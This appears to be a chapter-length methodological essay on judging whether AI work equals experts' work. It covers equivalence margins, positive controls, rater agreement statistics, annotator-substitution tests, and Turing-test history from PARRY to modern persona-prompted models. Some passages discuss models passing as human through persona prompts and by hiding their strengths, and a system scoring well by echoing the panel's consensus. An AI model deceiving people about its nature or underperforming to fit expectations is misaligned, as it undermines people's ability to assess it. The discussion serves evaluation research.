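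Isley and colleagues say that the AI's questions performed on par with the experts' in difficulty and in separating stronger from weaker students. Their own interval for difficulty contradicts this. Whether the questions were equivalent in separating students depends on the margin, which they never set, because the interval fits inside ±0.3 but not ±0.2. They also didn't assign the exams at random, and the two groups were studying different subjects. The study's strength is its outcome measure, but it needed a margin and random assignment to be a proper test of equivalence.

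*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) sets an equivalence margin but uses a weaker outcome measure. It compares AI-written questions with items from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and finds them equivalent within 0.2 standard deviations on some criteria but not all. Language models judged the questions. The paper justifies the 0.2 margin by a convention that smaller differences are trivial, which is unrelated to the purpose of an exam.

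### Positive controls

A panel may find no difference because there is none, or because it can't notice differences of that kind. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a difference they already know is there. For the golf club, they could delete a booking step from the human's manual and include both versions among the manuals to be graded. If graders don't prefer the complete one, their view that the AI's manual is just as good is very little evidence that it is. The planted fault should be about as serious as the margin, since a panel that spots a missing page might still overlook a wrong deposit.

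Text from an older model can serve as the control for the source question. The freelancers who rarely used language models would have failed this control.

The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity. Vague instructions, tired graders and disagreement among graders all make differences harder to detect. That makes it harder for a company to show that its product is better but easier to show that it is equivalent, which is why, the agency explains, assay sensitivity matters so much in equivalence trials. A drug trial can check its assay sensitivity by including a third group on placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial can't be relied on to compare two drugs.

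*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) shows how a large and precise equivalence result can mislead. Ten professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations on a 100-point scale. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others were patchworks of sentences or paragraphs from several. Across all 18,420 expert annotations, the single-system documents averaged 86.1 and the patchworks 86.9, which made them equivalent within the three-point margin.

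The team then showed three raters 102 pairs of matched passages and asked which one read like the work of a single consistent translator. They picked the coherent passage 87.3% of the time. So the raters could see the difference, but they had nowhere to record it on the scoring form, which only had room for a score on each segment. A control that uses a different question from the main test can reveal this kind of failure, but to show that the main test works, the control has to be scored on the same form.

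Researchers can also make the rest of a study conditional on the results from the controls. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, the detection software first had to separate control texts by more than 0.5 in its estimated probability of human authorship, with 95% confidence. Very few blind panels have to pass a test like that first, though it would be easy to add one.

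### What a large null result can establish

With enough judgments and a working panel, a null result does limit the size of the difference. Golub and colleagues collected 2,680 guesses about game-theory problems. If those guesses are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the judges' average accuracy is 49.0% to 52.8%. Even if the overlap between raters and problems halves the effective sample, the upper end stays below 54%. This is enough to conclude that students like these, working without feedback, average less than 55% on such problems, but it doesn't limit how much the problems themselves differ.

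Limits of this sort inform decisions in medicine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04. This makes a shortfall of more than about 7% unlikely, though it doesn't show that the two are equal. A health service can then decide whether to accept a shortfall of that size. The limit applies to the average, so a system could stay within it and still make a rare, serious kind of error.

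Researchers who did not set a margin can still publish the smallest difference that their data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for each of its null results, and calls the figures exclusion bounds because they were not chosen in advance as acceptable differences. If a bound is too wide to be useful, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. Reported this way, the concierge's ten out of 20 would appear as "true accuracy above about 67% ruled out", which few people would take as proof that the manuals are the same.

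## When experts disagree with one another

Collecting enough judgments can remove the effect of chance on a panel's result, but it can't make the graders better at grading. Without an answer key, researchers usually check graders by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often the graders judge the same item the same way.

Two graders can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement rate only loosely limits their accuracy. Suppose two equally accurate graders compare the same pairs of documents, never call a tie, and agree on 71% of the pairs, the average agreement rate among GDPval's graders. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Since they are equally accurate, each is right in half of those cases, or 14.5% of all pairs. In the other 71%, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. Their accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 14.5% to 85.5%.

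### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement can also be high just because the graders nearly always say the same thing. Suppose two graders each accept 950 of 1,000 manuals:

| | Second grader accepts | Second grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First grader accepts | 905 | 45 |
| First grader rejects | 45 | 5 |

They agree on 91% of the manuals, which sounds impressive. But if each had accepted 95% at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, which Vanbelle and Albert, in *Agreement Between an Isolated Rater and a Group of Raters*, trace to a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

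κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is 0.005/0.095, or about 0.05. If the graders had each accepted half the manuals and still agreed on 91%, kappa would have been 0.82.

The low kappa is the more useful number for a club that wants to catch bad manuals. Each grader rejected 50 manuals, but they rejected only five of the same ones, and chance alone would give two or three. Kappa is also sensitive to small changes when rejections are rare. If the graders had shared ten rejections instead of five, kappa would have tripled to 0.16.

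Researchers often describe kappa values in words, and the words depend on which scale they use. *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy* gives two scales, and a kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on one and "poor" on the other.

A high kappa doesn't mean that the raters are right. In *Diagnosis of nasal bone fractures on plain radiographs via convolutional neural networks*, two radiologists had a kappa of 0.67 with each other and only 0.28 to 0.41 with an AI model, so the model would have scored poorly if judged by its agreement with them. Yet the model was, if anything, better than the radiologists at detecting fractures. It had an 86% chance of ranking a random fractured nose above a random intact one, compared with 80% and 75% for the radiologists, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

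### Noise pulls results toward parity

To get from agreement to accuracy, one has to assume something about the graders' mistakes. The simplest assumption is that they make them independently and are equally likely to be right about every pair. If each is right with probability *a*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.71.

The solution above one half is *a* ≈ 0.82. Suppose that the AI's manual really is better in 30% of pairs. A grader correctly picks the AI's manual in 82% of those pairs and mistakenly picks it in 18% of the other 70%, so the AI appears to win about 37% of the time (0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18).

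| AI truly better | One grader, 82% accurate | Majority of three such graders | Grader who guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| 30% | 37% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% | 50% |

Noisy graders also understate the lead of an AI that is better than the experts. Grading more pairs doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. With a margin of 15 points below parity, a large enough study would pass the AI in the second row, which appears to be 13 points short but is really 20. Asking several graders about each pair does help if their mistakes are independent, but a majority vote won't correct a mistake they all share, such as being swayed by a glossy layout.

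The 82% is also an upper estimate, because graders could agree just as often while being right less often. Suppose 42% of the pairs are so easy that every grader gets them right, and the rest are so hard that every grader guesses. The graders would still agree 71% of the time (0.42 + 0.58/2), but they would be right only 71% of the time. If the AI were better in 30% of the easy pairs and 30% of the hard ones, it would appear to win about 42% of all the pairs.

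The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which a panel that guesses puts every system at parity, however bad the system is. Some expert panels do little better than guessing. *Artificial intelligence based prediction of first recurrence* tested how well 19 experts could predict the return of an eye disease. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they averaged 0.56 in the first session. An AI that matched them would have learned very little about the disease.

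### Can an AI stand in for one of the raters?

Sometimes the expert's output is a judgment, such as a diagnosis or an exam grade. In these cases, researchers can ask whether an AI disagrees with the experts more than the experts disagree with one another.

The oldest of these tests is the Williams index, from 1976. Vanbelle and Albert describe its published example, in which a laboratory testing blood for syphilis had to be compared with three reference laboratories. The index is the newcomer's average agreement with the group's members, divided by the average agreement between pairs of members. *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection* explains that a result above 1 means the newcomer agrees with the others at least as often as they agree among themselves.

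Vanbelle and Albert point out that the index doesn't correct for chance, so a system can pass without judging anything. The two graders who each accept 95% of manuals agree on 91% of them. A system that accepted every manual without reading it would agree with each grader 95% of the time, so its Williams index would be 0.95/0.91, or 1.04, and it would pass. Its kappa with either grader, which does correct for chance, would be zero.

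Radiologists have a similar test, called interchangeability, for deciding whether one scanning method can replace another when no independent test, such as surgery, can show which is right. Omoumi and Obuchowski describe it in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (2021). Researchers measure how often two readers agree when both use the current method, and how often two readers agree when one uses the current method and the other uses the new one. The methods are interchangeable if the second rate is lower by no more than a margin fixed in advance and the disagreements are of similar kinds. Zanchi and colleagues applied this test to spine scans in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* (2020), requiring the readers' findings to match exactly and resampling patients 1,000 times to get a confidence interval.

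Omoumi and Obuchowski prefer this to treating the current method as the answer key. The new method often makes the same errors as the current one, and counting those as correct makes its accuracy look far too high. Where the two differ, the current method might be wrong. They also insist that the new method pass for every kind of information doctors get from the current one, since a scan that is fine for slipped discs might miss bone marrow disease.

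Passing shows that a swap wouldn't noticeably add to the disagreement that patients already face. It says nothing about whether the readers are right.

*A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow* (Tromp, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports that an AI system for reading heart ultrasounds passed a test of this type. Three experienced readers and the AI each took 23 measurements from 602 scans. On the team's scale, 0 meant the AI differed from the readers as much as they differed from one another, and the margin was 0.25. For all 23 measurements, the estimate was below 0 and the whole confidence interval was below the margin. But the AI skipped images it rated as too poor, and on average returned only 88% of the measurements that all three readers had managed. The readers may also have differed partly because they chose different heartbeats to measure, rather than because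 they measured badly.

Other medical studies make the same comparison but rely on a null result. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion* reports that an AI's agreement with senior radiologists did not differ significantly from the seniors' agreement with mid-level colleagues (*p* = 0.074). Without a margin for how large a difference is acceptable, that result can't show that the AI is a suitable substitute.

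### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a test for researchers who want to label data with a language model instead of people. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, check whether the model or the left-out rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A draw counts for both.
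3. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the left-out rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the rater's share minus a margin, ε. If it is, the model beats that rater.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose two concierges accept a manual and a third rejects it. When the third is left out, a model that accepts the manual wins the item because it agrees with the other two and the third does not. Over many items, passing means the model predicts the rest of the panel about as well as a typical member does, allowing for the margin.

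Whether a model passes depends largely on the margin by which it may trail the people it would replace. When Calderon and colleagues varied this margin for four models across ten datasets, nearly every model passed at margins above 0.3 and nearly all failed below 0.05. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a model can be further behind experts than behind crowd workers and still pass. They allow the wider margin for experts partly because replacing an expert saves more money, a kind of reasoning the European Medicines Agency rejects for drugs.

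Almost any system would pass this test too if the panel guessed. If three graders flip coins to accept or reject 100 manuals, any system will, on average, agree with two of them as often as the third does. With a margin of 0.2, even a system that flips coins would usually pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose weak raters on purpose, and they ask researchers to report how well the raters agree.

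Lopsided scores also cause problems. In one of the ten datasets, people rated how consistent summaries were with their sources, and they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, was the only one to pass on consistency, because it also gave top scores often. Its ratings across the whole dataset barely correlated with people's (0.12). The paper suggests giving rare scores more weight.

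*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, addresses some of these problems. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and compares the mixed panel's agreement with the human panel's, using a measure that corrects for chance, as kappa does. The model passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%. Human agreement of 0.90 can therefore fall only to 0.89, but agreement of 0.30 can fall to 0.23.

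In a test of 18 models on 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The number rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt, though choosing the best of several attempts on the same data inflates the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but on a dataset about loneliness, swapping in even the best model lowered agreement from 0.90 among people to 0.61.

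Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one dataset of photographs, which had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is reassuring for a task where people were right 94% of the time, but in simulations, random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The team therefore recommends using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI-generated outputs fall below that. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the humans.

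### Closer to the experts than they are to each other

An AI can agree with experts more closely than they agree with one another, as the heart ultrasound system did. The difference between two readers' measurements includes both readers' random errors, while the difference between a reader's measurement and that of a system with no random error includes only the reader's. If the readers' errors are independent and all the measurements center on the same value, the average squared difference is half as large when a reader is compared with the system. The system needs no information that the readers lack. If all three readers overestimate the size of the heart by the same amount, a system that does so too will still agree with them more closely than they agree with one another.

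Calderon and colleagues prove a version of this for their own test. A system gets the highest possible score by always giving the panel's majority answer or, for numerical ratings, the panel's average. Beating individual experts on the test therefore means predicting the consensus. If one concierge notices a missing booking step and the other two don't, the system scores higher by agreeing with the two who missed it.

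Exam boards face the same issue with automated essay scoring. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) builds on rules that Williamson and colleagues published in 2012. Agreement between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements. It should also be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between human raters, and the average scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations. The paper's data include 27,000 French exam essays with two raters each and another 961 with at least nine each. A score based on nine raters is a much steadier reference than one based on two, so a model could easily be closer to it than a single rater is. That would be a good reason to prefer the model to a single rater, but not to the nine raters combined.

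### The same verdict for different reasons

Graders can agree on a verdict but disagree on the reasons for it. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 grade solutions to math problems in eleven languages, and native speakers reviewed 179 of them. The model and the native speakers agreed closely on whether the answer was correct (kappa = 0.93). They also judged whether the solver had noticed something important, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then dropped or misused it. There they agreed little more than chance would produce (kappa = 0.09).

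A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66, excluding the cases they found unclear, which suggests that the category was not simply too vague. The main problem was the instructions. When Beesetty gave the model the same wording the people had received, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. An AI grader that disagrees with experts may therefore have been asked a slightly different question.

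The model's original results also depended on the order in which a program checked the categories of failure, a choice that few readers would notice. Half of the failed solutions fitted more than one category, and the program assigned each to the first that matched. Depending on the order, this failure accounted for 26% to 76% of the total.

GDPval's agreement figure likewise measures only whether graders preferred the same file. Two concierges who both reject a manual, one because of its logo and the other because it lists the wrong deposit, count as agreeing.

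### When several answers are good

The noise calculation is valid only if one manual in each pair really is better. Otherwise, concierges can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Suppose that 82% of concierges prefer a short manual and 18% prefer a detailed one, and each is right about what would suit them. Two random concierges would again agree about 71% of the time, but there would be no noise to remove. A 37% win rate would accurately describe concierges' preferences, and "correcting" it to 30% would introduce an error.

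When graders disagree, researchers can partly tell whether the cause is noise or different standards by showing them the same pair of outputs again a few weeks later. Graders who contradict their earlier choices are noisy, while those who repeat their choices but differ from one another have different standards. The test doesn't settle whether all of those standards are good.

Allowing ties also helps. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that when graders have to choose A or B, you can't tell from the results how many of them saw no real difference. An even split could come from two camps with strong opinions or from graders who had no preference.

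Some exams deliberately use disagreement among experts. Vanbelle and Albert describe a test for trainee doctors at the University of Liège, with 34 clinical situations written to be unclear even to experts. Trainees had to say how a new piece of evidence changed the likelihood of a diagnosis. Eleven experts took the same test, and the intraclass correlation of their answers, another measure of agreement, was only 0.22. On 12 of the situations, no answer had the support of half the experts.

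A common solution is to drop the items on which experts disagree and score people on the rest. This removes the cases where judgment matters most, and it can change who does well. In one study of 39 trainees, one trainee ranked anywhere from 9th to 20th, depending on how the researchers handled the experts' disagreement. Testing an AI only on items with a consensus would likewise cover only the easier part of the job.

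When experts disagree for good reasons, their disagreement is useful information, and an AI that always gives the consensus answer hides it. For these cases, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, which a model fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. They also suggest testing each group of raters separately. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the team pooled all the raters. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters, whose views the pooled test had obscured by averaging them with everyone else's.

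## From equal outputs to equal ability

A concierge who has written a good booking manual for one golf club could probably write one for a club with different rules. The manual is part of her performance, the work she has actually produced. Her ability is what she could produce across the whole job, including tasks that nobody has given her yet. Employers infer ability from performance whenever they read a portfolio, and people who do the same with AI systems rely on four steps:

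1. Experts would notice if the author of a piece of work lacked an expert's ability.
2. Experts compared the system's work with their colleagues' on a sample of tasks and noticed no shortfall.
3. A system that matches experts on the sample would also match them on the rest of the job.
4. A system that would match experts on the whole job has an expert's ability.

Small panels and inconsistent graders are reasons to doubt step 2. Even a perfectly measured tie would not establish the other steps, and philosophers have argued about the last one since 1950.

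### Judging by behavior

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to tell which is which. The man tries to pass as the woman. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In this version, the machine has to fool the interrogator as often as the man did, which may not be 50% of the time.

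The interrogator can ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", including poetry and chess. This helps support the inference from the sampled tasks to the rest of the job, because a machine can't prepare for a few set tasks if the interrogator makes them up during the test. For the last step, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, summarize Turing's argument that if people can't distinguish a human from a machine, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. People credit one another with intelligence based on what they say and do.

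A machine might fail Turing's test because it thinks very differently from a person, an objection Turing called "very strong". Similarly, a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing replied that the objection doesn't matter if a machine does pass. Passing his test is therefore evidence that a machine thinks, but failing it is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

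Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who built programs to solve specialists' problems, wanted a test of expertise rather than of general conversation. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he proposed running the test in three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a judge who belongs to the US National Academies questions a fellow member and a computer without knowing which is which. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations, as with a colleague, and the conversation can stick to technical jargon so that the computer doesn't need to be good at small talk. The computer passes if the judge in at least one field can't reliably pick out the colleague.

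Feigenbaum's judges would be much harder to fool than Turing's average interrogator, and they could follow up on a suspicious answer, which GDPval's graders could not. But a pass would still mean only that the judges found no difference, so how much it shows depends on how many rounds they play. Feigenbaum also kept Turing's principle that the judgment is "about behavior not mechanism".

### The machine that looks up its answers

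*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, argued that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its output. Block first objected to relying on judges, because a good judge might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style and a gullible one might accept a mindless machine. ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s, looked for keywords such as "father" and answered with stock lines, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

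Block then set the judges aside and supposed there was a perfect standard for a sensible reply. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and copies the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three lines and copies the fourth. The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge could type, but Block thinks it plainly has no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

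Block claims only that some ways of producing the right behavior, such as looking it up, don't count as intelligent. He doesn't require a machine to work the way people do. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for their journals but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

Block is asking what intelligence is, so an imaginary machine is enough for his argument, even though nobody could build it. If the judge had 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 30 turns, the list would need at least 10^90 conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) challenges the example itself, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

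People who test real systems don't need to settle that dispute. The list would have to be so large that looking up answers can't explain success in a long, open conversation, though it could easily explain success on a short, fixed test. A system that had stored 220 good documents could do well on GDPval's 220 tasks and be useless on the next one, so it matters that the tasks are new to the system. How a system works is also evidence about what it will do on untried tasks. Someone who knew that Block's machine had only an hour of conversation on its list could predict that it would fail after an hour.

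### PARRY

In 1972, a real program that picked its answers from lists fooled experts. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues built the program, PARRY, at Stanford to simulate a paranoid patient in an interview by teletype. It searched each message for patterns that it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised its anger variable, a threat raised its fear variable, and its mistrust variable rose with both. PARRY then chose a ready-made reply from a list that suited the topic and the levels of the three variables. If it recognized nothing in the message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the topic or changed the subject.

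In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews …*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview the program PARRY and a real patient. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists, and asked which interview was with the program. Of those who replied, 21 of 41 psychiatrists and 32 of 67 computer scientists were right. Colby and Hilf concluded that experts could not distinguish the simulation from a patient.

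The test was easy for PARRY because nobody who suspected a machine got to question it. The interviewers didn't know that one of the patients was a program, because Colby and Hilf wanted to avoid irrelevant questions. The people reading the transcripts did know, but they couldn't ask anything. Colby and Hilf admit that PARRY would fail if people who understood both psychiatry and computers did the interviewing.

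According to Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974), PARRY couldn't handle typing errors, so an assistant corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before passing on their messages. Colby also reports that only three human patients took part, one of them six times. The judges were therefore mostly comparing PARRY with one person, and a different patient might have been easier to tell apart from it.

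Paranoia was also convenient to simulate because judges could explain the program's failures as symptoms. A psychiatrist asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it answered that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that the answer didn't follow, but suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

Colby then checked how much the test could detect. He made a version of PARRY that gave the same stock replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed, and sent its transcripts to another 200 psychiatrists.

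| Patient's transcript paired with one from | Judges who replied | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PARRY | 41 psychiatrists | 21 (51%) |
| PARRY | 67 computer scientists | 32 (48%) |
| PARRY giving random replies | 69 psychiatrists | 34 (49%) |

The judges did no better at spotting a program whose replies didn't depend on the conversation. This is a failed positive control, and Colby rightly concluded that the test was weak. The result is also evidence against the idea that experts would notice if an author lacked the relevant ability. These experts knew that one of the two interviews was with a machine, but they still didn't notice that one side wasn't responding to the other.

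The psychiatrists did much better when Colby asked about particular qualities. He sent paired transcripts to another 400 and asked each to rate every reply on four of 12 dimensions. PARRY and the patients differed significantly on seven. PARRY scored higher on failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness, while the patients scored higher on delusions. The other five showed no significant difference, but the raters didn't agree significantly with one another on two of those, depression and mania, so their ratings would have been unlikely to reveal one.

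The random version scored higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder and bizarreness, with the ordinary PARRY in between. The same kind of judge, reading the same kind of transcript, could therefore rank all three sensibly. But they couldn't use those impressions to identify the machine, perhaps because they expected a paranoid patient to be strange.

Despite these results, Colby called the simulation successful at the "input-output level" in *Modeling a paranoid mind* (1981), because clinicians couldn't tell it from a patient. He treated whether its internal structure resembled a patient's as a separate question. The distinction is sensible, but his own control experiment gives reason to doubt even the claim about inputs and outputs.

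### Seeming human

Modern language models are far better than PARRY, and the tests have improved too. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, published in May 2026, an interrogator chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. The 284 participants, undergraduates and paid online workers, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Jones and Bergen gave some models a "persona" prompt with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They told others only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background such as recent news.

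A further 205 online workers played 396 games lasting 15 minutes, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

| System | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
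| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

ELIZA was the positive control, and this time the judges usually recognized it as a machine. The extra time made no clear difference. Among online workers alone, LLaMa's rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, but a drop that size could easily be chance.

Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 with a persona was distinguishable from people. An interrogator who reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time, so something in the conversations separated the two. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this possible objection but answer that two real people would also differ in how human they seem. They think the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and that a machine can fit it better than a human does.

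The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without improving the model's knowledge or reasoning. Anyone who had seen only the 36% rate without the prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't pass. Performance can therefore understate ability as well as overstate it. Block similarly distinguishes a disposition to act intelligently from the capacity to do so, since an intelligent machine might not want to show its intelligence. Ben Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

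The test doesn't mainly measure expertise. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the better reasons for judging a witness to be human was the witness's lack of knowledge. One interrogator explained, "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test rewards a machine for copying human weaknesses and hiding its strengths, which is a bad aim for a science of intelligence. Turing's own example shows the problem. His imaginary witness, asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, since it has to seem more human than half the people it competes with. But that depends on the judges. PARRY's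 random replies did as well as real patients, even though the replies had no ability behind them.

The quality question avoids most of this problem, because getting the deposit wrong in a booking manual doesn't earn it a better grade. But graders can still mark down good work for a style they associate with machines.

Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that judges could always expose a machine that hadn't lived a human life. They could ask it to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or pens as weapons, and compare its ratings with averages from a survey of people. People's ratings come from years of associations with sounds, objects and bodies rather than from learned facts, and a machine with a different history wouldn't have those associations.

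Some of Jones and Bergen's results count against French. Asking about human experiences was one of the interrogators' least effective strategies, probably because models train on a great deal of text about such experiences. But a description of an experience is easier to copy from books than a whole pattern of snap ratings, and the interrogators had no survey to compare the answers with, so French's questions might still work. They would then reveal how a mind was formed rather than how capable it is, and French concluded that the Turing test is a test of human intelligence in particular. A system might rate cereal names very differently from people and still write an excellent manual for concierges.

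*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict Jones and Bergen. The team ran Turing's game in person with no time limit, and interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. Interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, so the model failed badly by Turing's original standard. They took an average of about 14 minutes to identify the computer, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other teams' models passed.

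The evidence for that explanation is weak. Game length didn't predict accuracy in Temtsin and colleagues' own data, and the four interrogators who decided within five minutes were all correct. A more likely reason is that they used an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, with a very different prompt, which told it to answer in formal language rather than the slang that worked for Jones and Bergen. Their result shows that GPT-4-Turbo couldn't pass with that prompt, but it doesn't refute the newer models' results.

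### Better than the judges

Human judges have trouble recognizing work that is better than their own. Suppose an AI system's booking manual handles a tax rule that none of the graders have heard of. They might ignore that paragraph, or take it for a mistake and prefer the human's version. They would judge it the same way if the system had made the rule up. A panel can therefore show that a system reaches the level the panel can check, but a tie doesn't show how far above that level the system might be.

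A panel can judge work that is better than what it could produce. Most chess players can follow a winning combination that they would never have found, and a grader who sees a tax rule explained, with a reference, can look it up. Feigenbaum relied on this when he described an "ultraintelligent" computer, whose theories would be new to everyone but would hold up to scrutiny once it explained them.

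Feigenbaum also noticed that such a computer would fail his test, because the judge would easily pick it out by answers no colleague could have come up with. It is therefore odd to require that a system be indistinguishable from an expert before accepting that it has expert ability, since this could rule out the best systems.

Judges' limits matter much less when a computer can check the work. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities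 certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The usual objections to matched outputs hardly apply to the proof. Nobody had to decide whether it looked like the work of a good mathematician, and gullible graders couldn't have let it through. It didn't have to be compared with a human proof, and Claude can't have looked the answer up, because no one had it.

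Still, the proof is evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A single success also doesn't show how often the system fails on problems of similar difficulty. Most expert work has no equivalent of Lean. A computer could check that a booking manual includes every step in the source file, but not whether a new concierge would find it easy to follow. For work like this, people must rely on graders.

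### The narrower claim

When a system's outputs match experts' outputs in a large, sensitive test, the result supports the prediction that the system can perform as well on new tasks of the same kind, under the same conditions, with similar judges finding about as little fault in its work as in the experts'. If those tasks are varied and new to the system, success on them would also be some evidence of a general skill, because it would be hard to explain by stored answers or a lucky match with the judges' expectations.

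How much the claim covers depends on the test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes Turing-test results like Jones and Bergen's as evidence of "generic human-likeness" in minutes-long text chats judged by strangers. GDPval's human-graded results are stronger evidence of expertise, because professionals examined realistic work from their own occupations. They support the claim that GPT-5.2 can do well-specified computer tasks to a standard these professionals accept. They are weaker evidence that it has a concierge's ability, which includes finding out what the manager wants and noticing when the booking file is wrong. To test those skills, a golf club would have to give the system a vague request or a faulty file and see what it did.

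## Inputs chosen to expose a difference

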